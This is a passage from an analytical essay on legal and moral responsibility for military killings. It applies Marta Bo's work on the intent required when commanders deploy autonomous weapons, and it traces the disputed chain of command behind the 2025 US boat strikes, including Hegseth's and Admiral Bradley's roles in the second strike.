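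In a 2021 article in the Journal of International Criminal Justice, Marta Bo, who studies international criminal law, examines how the intent required for the crime of attacking civilians applies to people who use autonomous weapons, including those who knowingly take a risk. Her work suggests an answer to Heller. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it sometimes mistakes civilians for fighters differs from a soldier who makes an honest mistake, because the commander had time to think and knew the danger in advance. Treating the resulting deaths as accidents would excuse the commander's decision to launch, which a court could have judged.

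This seems the better way to frame the problem, and it also works for decision-support software. Judging the Minab strike then depends on what officials knew about the state of their records before the campaign began. If they knew that many entries were ten years old and still sped up the approvals, they risked other people's lives, and calling the strike an honest mistake would be too generous. If they had good reason to think the records were current, Heller's comparison holds.

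Ottenheimer's standard for accountability is broader than criminal law. He complains that Palantir never had to answer for the harm, and a company can do that by paying compensation, losing a contract or opening its records, without anyone going to prison. All of these would still be possible if there were a gap in the law of war crimes.

### The orders for the boat strikes

The American campaign against boats that the government accuses of carrying drugs suggests that responsibility can be unclear even when people make the decisions. Ottenheimer's November 2026 title, "Hegseth Claims Every Boat Strike as His Own Order", as listed on his site, makes the chain of command sound simple, but it had looked complicated a year earlier.

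The dispute is about an attack on 2 September 2025. According to The Washington Post (2025), a surveillance aircraft followed a boat with 11 people on board while analysts in command centres grew more confident that they were carrying drugs. Two people with direct knowledge of the operation told the paper that Hegseth gave a spoken order, and one said it was "to kill everybody". A missile set the boat on fire, and a second strike killed two survivors.

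Hegseth's spokesman called the story "completely false". Defense One's *The D Brief* (2025) reports that three days later the White House and the Pentagon confirmed that the second strike had happened and that Hegseth had authorised it. But the White House denied that he had ordered everyone on board killed. Bloomberg Government's *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike* (2025) reports that the White House attributed the order for the second strike to the commander, Admiral Frank Bradley.

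The next day, Hegseth said he had decided to make the call himself on the first couple of strikes because a leader would want to "own that responsibility", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In the same remarks he also distanced himself, saying that he had watched the first strike live, left for other meetings, and learned the full sequence of events a couple of hours later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Says He Didn’t Watch Strike That Hit Drug Boat Survivors* (2025).

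These statements can all be true, which makes responsibility hard to assign. Hegseth could have authorised the operation while Bradley ordered the second missile. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Bradley consulted Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, the top lawyer at Joint Special Operations Command, before he gave the order. Hegseth can therefore point to Bradley's judgement, and Bradley can point to Hegseth's authorisation and his own consultation with a lawyer. Officials can shift responsibility in this way even when no software is involved.

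The argument over the exact words may also matter less than it seems. Anderson and Orpett (2025) argue in *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike* that the administration's actions raise serious legal concerns even if nobody gave an order to kill everybody. Those concerns extend to the people at the bottom of the chain of command. A United Nations expert said in September 2026 that the strikes may be war crimes, according to Campbell (2026) in *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*. Troops who refuse an order to take part also run serious risks.

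By 10 November 2026 the campaign had killed at least 240 people. Hegseth, facing calls for his impeachment, described the strikes as lawful and successful (Roza, 2026, *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*). If he has now claimed that he ordered every strike, as Ottenheimer's title says, there is little doubt left about who is responsible for the orders. Whether anyone will hold him responsible is a separate question, the same one Ottenheimer raised about Palantir in Iraq.
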